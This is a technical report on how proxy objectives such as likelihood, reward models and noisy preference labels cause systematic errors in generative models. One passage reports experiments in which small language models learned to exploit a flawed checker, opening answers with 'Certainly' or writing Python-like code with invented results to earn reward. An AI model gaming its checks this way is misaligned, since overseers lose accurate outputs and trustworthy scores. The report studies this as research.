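# Proxy objectives in generative model training and the systematic errors they cause

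## Generative models and the stand-ins used to train them

A generative model is a probability distribution over some kind of data, such as text, images or sound, from which a computer can draw new examples. Chatbots and image generators both use such models. To build one, engineers collect many existing examples and adjust the parameters of a neural network until its outputs resemble them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses $p_{data}$ for the unknown distribution the examples came from and $p_\phi$ for the distribution defined by a network with parameters $\phi$. The goal of training is to find the $\phi$ that brings $p_\phi$ closest to $p_{data}$.

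Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To generate a text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

Nobody can carry out this search exactly, because the process behind the examples is unknown and the builders can't directly compute how close the model has come to it. People also often want outputs that differ from the collected examples. The builders therefore optimise a *proxy objective*, which is any measurable quantity used in place of closeness to the distribution they care about. In a post on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, OpenAI gives the usual reason for using a proxy, which is that the real objective is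 difficult or costly to measure.

Summary writing illustrates all of these substitutions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, and documented nearly every choice they made. Their models are small and old by present standards, but Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) still use the task to compare current tuning methods in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*.

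### Two meanings of "true distribution"

Lai and colleagues call $p_{data}$ the "true distribution", but elsewhere "true" refers to what people actually want, as when Monteiro Paes and colleagues write of true user preferences. This report uses separate names for the two. The *data distribution*, $p_{data}$, is the process that produced the training examples. The *intended distribution* is the distribution of outputs the builders want.

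*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) illustrates the gap between matching the training data and answering well with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should contain the information that people believe it, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Yet if half the writers in the training text hold the misconception, a model that matched the data distribution perfectly would assert it about half the time. Similarly, many programmers make the same mistakes, but a coding assistant should write like the best programmers, who may be rare in the data.

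So a model that fits the data perfectly can still be bad. The intended distribution is also hard to define. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments". When two of the researchers compared the same pair of summaries from one of their models, they agreed on which was better only 73% of the time.

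### What stands in for what

| What the builders would like to use | What they use | In the Reddit example |
|---|---|---|
| The intended distribution | Collected data | Summaries that users wrote of their own posts |
| The data distribution | A finite sample | 123,169 posts with their summaries |
| Closeness of two distributions | A computable loss | Average log-probability of the users' summaries |
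| Every possible distribution | A model family | Transformer networks with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters |
| Exact sampling | An approximate sampler | Always taking the most probable token |
| Human judgement | A reward model or metric | A network that predicts which summary a rater prefers |

Reddit users often add a summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) to their long posts, and the training examples came from a dataset of about 3 million such posts. Nobody had asked the users to make their summaries complete or accurate. About two thirds of the posts that remained after filtering are about relationships.

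News datasets have a similar problem. In XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, the journalist's introductory sentence serves as the summary of each article. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), annotators checked 500 of these sentences and found that 76.9% contained something the article did not support. Most of it was presumably true, since the journalists knew the background. Models trained on XSum produced unsupported material in 73% to 79% of their summaries, but over 90% of the outside information they added was erroneous.

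How far the data distribution lies from the intended distribution depends a great deal on the dataset. For a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the dataset's reference summary. *References Matter* (2025) measures word overlap with summaries that crowd workers wrote for the purpose, and the same dataset's references score below nearly every model output. But in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues compared human summaries from five other datasets with summaries from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and annotators ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

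The builders see only a finite sample of the data distribution. A fresh sample of 123,169 Reddit posts would have given a slightly different model, and these differences shrink as samples grow. But a fresh sample would still have a large share of relationship posts, because that share comes from the site and the filtering rule.

To fit a model to the sample, the builders need a number for how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*:

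$$D_{KL}(p_{data}\,\|\,p_\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}\left[\log p_{data}(x)-\log p_\phi(x)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the difference between an example's log-probability under the data distribution and under the model, averaged over examples from the data distribution. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which distribution comes first, because the average is taken over that one. Suppose the data distribution gives two outputs probability 0.5 each and the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51 with the data first and 0.37 with the model first, using natural logarithms. If the model gives the second output zero probability, the divergence becomes infinite with the data first but only 0.69 with the model first, so minimising it with the data first forces a model to give some probability to everything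 that occurs in the data.

Nobody can compute this quantity either, because it contains the unknown $\log p_{data}$. But that term does not depend on $\phi$, so minimising the divergence comes to the same thing as maximising the average log-probability that the model gives to the data. This is *maximum likelihood*. In practice the average runs over the $N$ examples in the sample, and training minimises

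$$\hat{L}(\phi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\phi(x^{(i)}).$$

The Reddit model is trained to raise the probability of each user's summary, given the post. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this loss is a flawed stand-in for quality because it doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it rewards putting probability on the bad summaries in the data as well as the good ones.

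A model's loss can be almost unrelated to the quality of its outputs. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, consider an excellent image model mixed with noise, so that 99% of its outputs are noise. The mixing lowers the log-likelihood of an image by at most $\log 100$, about 4.6 nats, whereas competing models can differ by thousands even on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

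The search for $\phi$ also covers only the distributions that one network design can represent. *Misspecification* is the case in which no setting of the parameters matches the data distribution exactly. As Theis and colleagues explain, most training objectives lead to the same model when there is unlimited data and no misspecification. Misspecification can make different objectives produce very different models. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round bell curve to data from a mixture of several. Minimising KL divergence with the data distribution as the first argument stretched the curve over all the data and the empty regions between clusters. Minimising either of two other measures of distance gave a curve that fitted one cluster well and ignored the rest. The choice of loss therefore determined the kind of error in the fitted model.

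After training, outputs usually come from an altered or approximate version of $p_\phi$. Most systems reshape the token probabilities before each draw with a setting called temperature. Values below 1 make likely tokens more likely, and a value of 0 always selects the most probable token. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) puts the typical defaults between 0.6 and 1.0, though Mistral suggests 0.15 for some of its models. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0 because it produced better summaries. Truncation rules entirely discard the tail of unlikely tokens, where the model's estimates are least reliable. Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, also sample approximately because they use a finite number of steps. Many also use guidance, which steers the sampler away from the model's original distribution by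 exaggerating the difference between two of its predictions.

Judging summaries by hand is slow, so researchers have long relied on automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. On the XSum dataset, Maynez and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.20 between ROUGE scores and human judgements of faithfulness. Flaws in the dataset's reference summaries partly explain this, because ROUGE scores are calculated against them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) reports that systems with higher ROUGE scores on XSum tended to get lower human ratings for faithfulness. The correlation became much more positive when the researchers replaced the dataset's references with summaries by freelance writers.

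### Reward models and the KL penalty

A *reward model* is a model that predicts which outputs people prefer, and builders use its predictions to train or select outputs. Stiennon and colleagues hired raters, showed them pairs of summaries and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Their reward model gives each summary $y$ a number $r(y)$, and training fits these numbers to the raters' choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

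$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. A difference of 1 corresponds to raters choosing the higher-rated summary about 73% of the time.

This case involves more stand-ins than the table's single row shows. The reward model stands in for the raters, and the raters stand in for the researchers, with whom they agreed 77% of the time. The researchers stand in for anyone who might read the summary. Some recent work drops the human raters. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026), for example, uses the same Reddit data but gets the reward from a frozen copy of the model in training.

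The next step is to tune the model towards high reward. The *base model*, $\pi_{base}$, is the model before this tuning. Maximising reward alone would be a mistake even with a flawless reward model, according to Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, because the best solution would put all its probability on the single highest-rated output. Builders therefore add a *KL penalty*, a charge with weight $\lambda$ for moving the tuned model $\pi$ away from the base model. Leaving the post out of the notation, they maximise

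$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{base}).$$

Rafailov and colleagues give another reason for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on outputs like those in its training data, and the penalty keeps the tuned model's outputs close to them. Stiennon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05 in their main runs.

The $\pi$ that maximises this objective is the base model reweighted by a factor that grows with the reward, a *tilted distribution*:

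$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{base}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Up to a constant, the reward minus the penalty equals $-\lambda$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to this tilted distribution. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest only when $\pi$ equals the tilted distribution.

If the base model gives two summaries equal probability and the reward model rates one of them higher by 1, the tilted distribution with $\lambda=0.5$ favours the higher-rated summary by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1. Given only those two choices, it would produce that summary 88% of the time, although by the Bradley–Terry formula the raters would prefer it only 73% of the time. With $\lambda=0.05$ the odds would be about 485 million to 1. Real training does not get that far. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three common tuning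 algorithms fall well short of the theoretical optimum. But the formula treats a point of reward given by mistake the same as a point given for a better summary.

The claim at issue is that when a stand-in differs from the thing it replaces, the resulting errors tend to lean in a fixed direction. These errors are *systematic* because they remain after averaging over some source of randomness, such as data draws, training runs or samples. More data of the same kind or more runs of the same procedure would not remove them.

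## What makes an error systematic rather than random

Statisticians separate systematic from random error with the *bias–variance decomposition*. Suppose a training procedure predicts a number whose correct value is $y$. The prediction $f$ varies because training involves chance, and $\bar f$ is the average over everything that chance could have produced. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

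$$\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2]=(\bar f-y)^2+\mathbb{E}[(f-\bar f)^2]$$

The difference $\bar f-y$ is the *bias*, or systematic error. The last term is the *variance*, which measures the typical size of the random error $f-\bar f$. The split is exact because the random errors average to zero. Averaging the predictions of very many runs would remove the variance but not the bias.

"Chance" needs spelling out, though. A neural network's predictions depend on which examples happened to land in its training set. They also depend on the random starting values of its parameters, which a number called the seed determines. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich Regimes* (2022) therefore divides the error into four terms:

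$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{seed}}+V_{\text{data, seed}}$$

The last term is the variance that neither source explains alone. As a toy example, suppose the correct value is 10 and only two datasets and two seeds exist.

| Prediction | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Dataset B | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Average | 13 | 11 | 12 |

The mean squared error of 6 consists of 4 from squared bias, 1 from the choice of dataset and 1 from the seed, with zero interaction. But a researcher who has only dataset A, trains with both seeds and averages the results will get 13, and will estimate the systematic error as 3 when it is 2. This mistake is easy to make because researchers commonly run several seeds on one fixed training set. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) uses that practice to estimate only the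 variance due to optimisation, and treats the variance due to sampling the data separately.

The interaction term can also be large. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) finds that a simplified network's variance can grow without limit when the network is just big enough to fit its training data exactly, even if every label is correct. The interaction between data and seed causes this growth, so averaging over datasets removes it.

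An error is random only over a particular source of chance, such as the choice of dataset or seed. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) defines one bias over datasets and another over seeds, and the two can differ for the same network. Generative models add at least two more sources of chance, the drawing of each output and the choice of raters. If one training run yields a chatbot that overuses a certain phrase, the error is systematic over that chatbot's outputs, but it is random over training runs if other runs overuse other phrases. Similarly, a rater who dislikes bullet points makes a systematic error over items, which may cancel out over a large pool of raters.

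The general definition needs a measured error $e$ and a source of randomness $S$, with everything else held fixed:

$$\text{systematic error}=\mathbb{E}_S[e],\qquad \text{random error}=e-\mathbb{E}_S[e]$$

A claim that some error is systematic is incomplete until it names both $e$ and $S$.

### Where a misspecified model ends up

With unlimited data, a model fitted by maximum likelihood converges to the optimum of its training objective, whether or not that optimum describes the data distribution correctly. The econometrician Halbert White gave the standard treatment in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). He showed that the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit without assuming that the model family contains the true distribution.

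The main step is short. The training loss is an average over $N$ examples, so by the law of large numbers it approaches its expected value as $N$ grows. That expected value equals the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, plus a constant. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, concludes that the fitted parameters approach

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi D_{KL}(p_{data}\,\|\,p_\phi).$$

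Under misspecification, the fit still converges to $\phi^*$, even though $p_{\phi^*}$ differs from $p_{data}$. Statisticians call $\phi^*$ the *pseudo-true parameter*. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017), Peter Huber proved this convergence in 1967, and Hirotugu Akaike noticed five years later that the limit minimises the KL divergence. White then built these ideas into a general framework, with tests for detecting misspecification.

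The lecture notes also derive that the typical distance between a fit and $\phi^*$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as much data halves it. The gap between $p_{\phi^*}$ and $p_{data}$ does not depend on $N$.

Fortunati and colleagues give the example of fitting a bell curve to measurements that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The best-fitting bell curve has the right mean and variance, but it underestimates how often extreme measurements occur. About 1 measurement in 290 falls more than four standard deviations from the mean under the Laplace distribution, compared with about 1 in 16,000 under the bell curve. A million measurements would determine the mean to within about a thousandth of a standard deviation but would not reduce the error in the tails. White notes this possibility in the abstract, writing that the estimate "may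 or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the pseudo-true parameter $\phi^*$ "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification", and adds that "variance robustness is not target robustness". Statisticians can adjust their error bars for misspecification with a sandwich estimator. The adjusted bars accurately describe how much the estimate would vary with fresh data, but they are centred on $\phi^*$, which may be the wrong value.

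The theorem doesn't fully apply to neural networks. It assumes a single best $\phi$, but swapping two hidden units in a network changes the parameters without changing the outputs. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Still, the first step of the argument needs only an average over independent examples, so it covers proxies other than likelihood. With enough comparisons, a reward model approaches whatever best predicts the raters' choices, including those they make for bad reasons.

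### Three tests and their blind spots

If a chatbot's answers are too long, researchers can test whether the error is systematic by adding training data of the same kind and checking whether the excess shrinks. An excess that levels off above zero is systematic over data draws, provided the researchers have also averaged over seeds and outputs. But some systematic errors also shrink with more data. When maximum likelihood fits a bell curve to 5 measurements, the fitted variance is 20% too low on average. With 500 measurements, it is 0.2% too low. Someone who only added data would mistake this for random error, but at any fixed sample size it has a definite direction and averaging over datasets does not remove it.

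Repeating the process and averaging is more direct, but only if the repeats vary the part of the process in question. A thousand answers from one chatbot don't show what another training run would have produced. The repeats must also be independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges amount to about two independent votes, because they tend to be wrong on the same items. Averaging over such a panel removes far less error than the number of judges suggests, and leaves their shared errors in place.

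The remaining option is to change the proxy, as Theis and colleagues did when they fitted their bell curve with three different measures of distance. If a chatbot's answers get shorter when its builders swap the reward model, the old reward model was probably part of the cause. If nothing changes, the two reward models may share the flaw, as they would if both sets of raters liked long answers. A single swap can also mislead, because even two runs with the same reward model would differ somewhat.

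Researchers can add data and average results to find what a procedure tends toward, but they need independent knowledge of the right answer to tell whether that result is wrong. In this case, they would need to know how long the answers should have been. This is why controlled studies of noisy rewards mostly use arithmetic, mathematics and code.

### Random flips and a constant bonus

Pairwise preferences, the raw material of reward models, show how differently the two kinds of error behave. Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B. Now suppose that each recorded choice has a 20% chance of being the wrong way round, for reasons unrelated to the answers, such as a slip of the mouse. The share of recorded choices that favour A becomes

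$$0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.2=0.68.$$

If raters prefer response A to response B 80% of the time and a random 20% of their labels are flipped, A still wins 68% of the comparisons. In general, a flip rate $\varepsilon$ turns a preference $p$ into $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$, which stays on the same side of one half as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. But the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall from 1.39 to 0.75. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are the difference between the two rewards, so a reward model fitted to these labels will understate A's lead by nearly half. More labels will bring the estimate closer to 0.75 rather than 1.39, so the random flips cause a systematic error in the estimated strength of preference.

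Random flips distort strong preferences most. When 20% of labels are flipped, the recorded share can never exceed 0.8, so a unanimous preference shows up as a log-odds of 1.39 instead of infinity. The flips also turn a correctly specified Bradley–Terry model into a misspecified one. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with a true share of 0.8. Log-odds add in this model, so A should beat C with log-odds of 2.77, a share of 94%. After the flips, the two smaller steps imply log-odds of 1.51 for A over C, but the labels comparing A and C directly give 1.18, so no set of rewards fits all three comparisons.

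A constant bonus is worse because it can reverse the raters' preference, and more data then makes the mistake more certain. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better, so that the true log-odds in favour of the longer one are −0.5, but raters add 1 to any longer answer. The log-odds become +0.5, and raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time instead of 38%. The chance that the majority picks the better answer is about 10% with 25 comparisons and below 1% with 101.

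Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error in an experiment where they fully controlled the reward. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, rewarding each answer that an automatic checker accepted, and then made the checker err in various ways. They define noise as random if, given whether the answer is correct, it doesn't depend on the question or the answer, and as systematic if it is a function of the question and the answer. Moderate random noise (wrongly accepting 20% of bad answers, or wrongly rejecting 50% of good ones) slowed learning but had little effect on final performance.

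Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and stopped improving at 64.3% correct, according to Gupta and Joshi, against 85.6% with an undamaged checker. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The rate of false acceptances at the start of training didn't predict the damage. In some runs the rate began very low and the model still collapsed, because the outcome depended on whether the model could learn to trigger the error.

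Systematic errors aren't always so harmful. Egashira and colleagues also made the checker reject correct answers in a common mathematical format. The model stopped using the format, and its final performance was close to that of the clean run. A systematic error does lasting damage mainly when moving towards it raises the proxy score.

Random noise in the rewards can also make training fail. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A different model, with 8 billion parameters, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

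### Correcting for random flips

Because random flips distort the average in a known way, a builder who knows the flip rate can undo the distortion. In the example, $(0.68-0.2)/0.6$ recovers 0.8. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, did the same for the loss function of any classifier with two classes. Let $t$ be the prediction, $y$ the recorded label (+1 or −1) and $\ell(t,y)$ the ordinary loss. When both labels flip at the same rate $\varepsilon$, their corrected loss is

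$$\tilde\ell(t,y)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(t,y)-\varepsilon\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. If the true label is $y$, the training set records $y$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-y$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging the two corrected losses with these probabilities as weights cancels the $\ell(t,-y)$ terms and leaves exactly $\ell(t,y)$. Training on noisy labels with the corrected loss therefore has the same optimum, in expectation, as training on clean labels with the original loss.

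The correction also works when the two labels flip at different rates, which matters because unequal rates can change a classifier's decisions. Suppose 30% of positive examples are labelled negative and every negative example is labelled correctly. Without correction, a classifier fitted to these labels predicts "positive" only when the true probability of a positive exceeds 71%, even with unlimited data, although the right threshold is 50%. So labelling errors that are random for each example can push the classifier's decisions consistently in one direction.

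The price of the correction is more variance. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ magnifies the influence of each label, fivefold at a flip rate of 0.4. Natarajan and colleagues nevertheless reached over 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted. The other difficulty is that somebody has to know the flip rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck for using such methods in practice, since estimating the rates takes clean labels, several noisy labels per example or further assumptions. (Natarajan and colleagues treated the rates as settings to tune by cross-validation.)

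Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, extend this analysis to methods that tune a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They prove that if the two kinds of example are well separated in the model's internal representation and the dataset is large enough, the model's error stays close to zero for flip rates up to almost one half. With poorly separated data, the number of examples needed grows with the flip rate $\varepsilon$ at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Compared with no flips, this factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 at 0.4. Their experiments with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

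Im and Li measure error by whether the model ranks each pair correctly. The correct ranking survives random flips in the example above, and this measure doesn't detect a preference with the right sign but the wrong strength. Strength matters when training includes a KL penalty. A reward difference of 0.75 with penalty weight $\lambda$ has the same effect on the tuned model as a difference of 1.39 with a weight nearly twice as large, so the tuned model stays closer to the base model than its builders intended.

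El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a version of this for GRPO, a tuning method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks to $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ times its error-free value. With a fixed KL penalty, training converges to a strictly lower success rate than it would without these errors, however long it runs. Gupta and Joshi reconcile this result with the finding that random noise only delays learning. They note that random errors mostly slow learning, but lower final accuracy under a KL penalty or a fixed training budget.

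El Mansouri and colleagues then corrected the rewards, following Natarajan and colleagues. On school mathematics problems, a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 74.3% accuracy with clean rewards and 65.9% with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.3. The correction raised the latter to 70.6%. With real reward models in place of artificial noise, the largest gain was from 52.5% to 59.2%, and on programming problems one model gained only 0.13 points.

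Real reward models are a harder case than pure flips because their error rates differ from question to question and change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe one checker that went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated a single pair of error rates for each reward model by showing it correct answers and deliberately corrupted ones, so their estimates don't capture this variation.

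A correction for random flips can make a systematic error worse. In the length example, the recorded share for the longer answer is 0.62, while the true share among careful raters is 38%. A builder who assumes that 20% of labels are flipped at random will compute $(0.62-0.2)/0.6$ and conclude that 70% of careful raters prefer the longer answer.

### When no single output is wrong

Some errors are invisible in any one output. Suppose people with glasses should appear in 10% of an image model's portraits but appear in 30%. The excess is a systematic error, even though each portrait may be flawless and chance determines whether it shows glasses.

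The definition gives a clear answer as long as $e$ measures the right thing. Let $e$ be 1 for a portrait with glasses and 0 for one without, minus the intended rate of 0.10. Each portrait then gives 0.9 or −0.1, and the average over many portraits is 0.20. The excess is therefore a systematic error over output samples, although no individual portrait contains it. Detecting it takes a fair number of portraits. A model with the correct rate would show glasses in three or more portraits out of 10 about 7% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence of an excess. In a batch of 100, 30 portraits with glasses against an expected 10 would be overwhelming evidence.

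Averaging removes random error from a measurement, but researchers must first choose what to measure, such as how often generated portraits show glasses. That rate alone doesn't identify the cause of an error. Suppose 30% of a model's portraits show glasses, and this is too many. If 30% of the training portraits also show glasses, the model matches its data and the error lies in how the data was collected. If only 10% do, the error arose in training or sampling. If other training runs give 3% or 12%, part of the excess is random across runs, even though every user of this particular model will encounter it.

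### Drift towards the training examples

A diffusion model flexible enough to minimise its training loss exactly would be useless, because it would memorise its training set. To train a diffusion model, builders add noise to an image and have a network predict the clean original, with squared error as the loss. The best prediction is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is. Under the data distribution, that average would cover every plausible image, but builders compute the loss only on the training set, so its exact minimiser averages over training images alone. When little noise remains, one training image dominates the average, and the sampler ends up reproducing it.

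Developers avoid this by stopping training early, when the *test loss* (the same loss on images kept out of training) reaches its minimum. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) shows that a milder form of the problem begins before that point.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, and had pairs of networks generate images from identical starting noise. Two networks that had learned only the general distribution of faces should produce nearly the same image, and early in training they did. Then, while the test loss was still falling, the images grew apart, and some came to resemble faces in each network's own training set. By a standard criterion for replication, on average fewer than one image in a thousand was a copy at any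 stage of training. The researchers call this *biased generalization*.

To see why the test loss doesn't reveal that a network is leaning towards its training examples, the researchers used artificial sequences of symbols for which they could compute the ideal prediction exactly. They could then split the loss into two terms. One is the loss the network would get if it learned from the ideal predictions. The other depends on how the actual examples happen to differ from those predictions. This second term averages to zero on fresh examples but not on the training set, so training can keep lowering it by leaning towards the training examples, without any effect on the test loss. In these experiments, networks first learned coarse patterns, for which they had plenty of data, and two networks trained on different sets agreed on them. There was too little data to determine the finer patterns,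 so the networks approximated them from the particular examples they had. This improved their predictions on new sequences but also pulled their outputs towards the training set.

Whether a network's pull towards its training examples counts as systematic depends on the quantity measured. If $e$ is the difference between a generated face and the face an ideal model would have drawn from the same noise, networks trained on different sets are pulled towards different faces. Much of the error should cancel over many training sets, which makes it largely random over data draws. If $e$ is instead how much more similar a network's outputs are to its own training examples than fresh draws from the data distribution would be, the pull has the same sign for every training set, so averaging doesn't remove it. People who worry about privacy or copyright care about the second quantity.

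These networks are small, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues did not test large image generators or other kinds of generative model. In the artificial task, the biased phase shrank sharply with more data. It was widest with 5,000 training sequences, narrower with 12,000 and negligible with 70,000. Adding data would therefore have made the drift look like random error, although with the smaller training sets it consistently favoured the training examples.

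## Errors from likelihood and squared-error training

As the bell curves of Theis and colleagues illustrated, the choice of loss decides which way a misspecified model errs. In a simpler case, it is easy to calculate by how much. Suppose the data distribution is an equal mixture of two bell curves, N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), where the first number is the mean and the second the variance, and the builders fit a single bell curve to it. If the fitted curve has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average log-likelihood of the data is

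$$-\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+(\mathbb{E}[x]-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The likelihood is highest when $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ equal the mean and variance of the data, which are 0 and 10. The spread within each peak contributes 1 to the variance, and the peaks' distance of 3 from the centre contributes 9.

Maximum likelihood therefore puts the peak of the fitted density at 0, where there are hardly any data. Its value there is 0.126, about 28 times the true density of 0.0044. A quarter of the model's samples fall between −1 and 1, compared with 2.3% of the data. White's result implies that more data would only bring the fit closer to N(0, 10).

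The reverse KL divergence, $D_{KL}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{data})$, averages over the model's outputs instead of the data. The best fit under this objective is almost exactly one of the two peaks. Around that peak the model's density is twice the true density, which contributes $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the divergence. Missing the other peak adds nothing, because the model almost never produces anything there.

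| Fitted curve | KL divergence, data first | KL divergence, model first |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), covering both peaks | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1), covering one peak | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Fitting either peak gives the same minimum loss, so the starting values of the parameters determine which peak the model fits. If half of all runs found each peak, their pooled outputs would match the data. The choice of peak would then be a random error across training runs, although each model would still miss half of the data distribution.

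Older image models show a similar contrast. Variational autoencoders maximise a lower bound on the likelihood. Generative adversarial networks train against a second network that is trained to distinguish their outputs from real data, an objective related to one of the alternative distances that Theis and colleagues tested. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) found evidence that variational autoencoders produce worse samples than adversarial networks but are less prone to leaving out parts of the data.

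A model can have a good likelihood and still produce poor samples, as in the earlier example with 99% noise. Theis and colleagues describe the reverse case, a model that stores the training images and returns one of them with imperceptible noise added. Its samples look excellent, but it gives new images a very poor likelihood. If 99% of a model's outputs come from this lookup table and 1% from a model with a good likelihood, nearly all the samples look real, and the log-likelihood is again at most 4.6 nats lower than that of the second model alone. Likelihood training does little to correct errors that reduce the likelihood so slightly.

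Substitutes for the likelihood can be worse proxies than the likelihood itself. One common method drew samples from a model, placed a small bell curve around each, and measured how probable the test images were under the resulting distribution. On images of handwritten digits, Theis and colleagues found that samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats and samples from a simple clustering model scored 313, so choosing models by this measure would have favored the clustering model over a perfect one.

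### Squared error and the conditional mean

Many models predict a single value and train on the squared difference between that value and the outcome. If the outcome $y$ is uncertain given the input, the expected loss for a prediction $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(y)+(\mathbb{E}[y]-f)^2.$$

The model can only reduce the second term, so the best prediction is the *conditional mean*, the average of all outcomes that could follow the input. With the two peaks above, that prediction is 0, a value that almost never occurs. Minimising squared error is the same as fitting a bell curve of fixed width by maximum likelihood, so the two examples are closely related. In a video where a ball may roll left or right, the best next frame under squared error contains two faint balls. If an edge could lie in many nearby positions, the average of the possible images shows a blurred edge.

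Researchers have measured this effect in weather forecasting. GraphCast, a 2023 neural network trained with squared error, predicts the global weather six hours ahead and reaches longer lead times by taking its own forecasts as input. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) explains why its forecasts are too smooth. If a forecast has a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, squared error penalises it once for the missing storm and again for the storm that shouldn't be there. A forecast without any storm gets only the first penalty.

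In their simplest version, the actual weather has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the actual weather. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as real weather has an error of 1, no better than always forecasting the long-run average. Halving its variability reduces the error to 0.75.

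Small weather features are harder to predict than large ones, so training makes the model flatten them more. GraphCast's grid points are a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator. Yet in its five-day forecasts, variations with a wavelength of about 1,250 km had lost a quarter of their energy.

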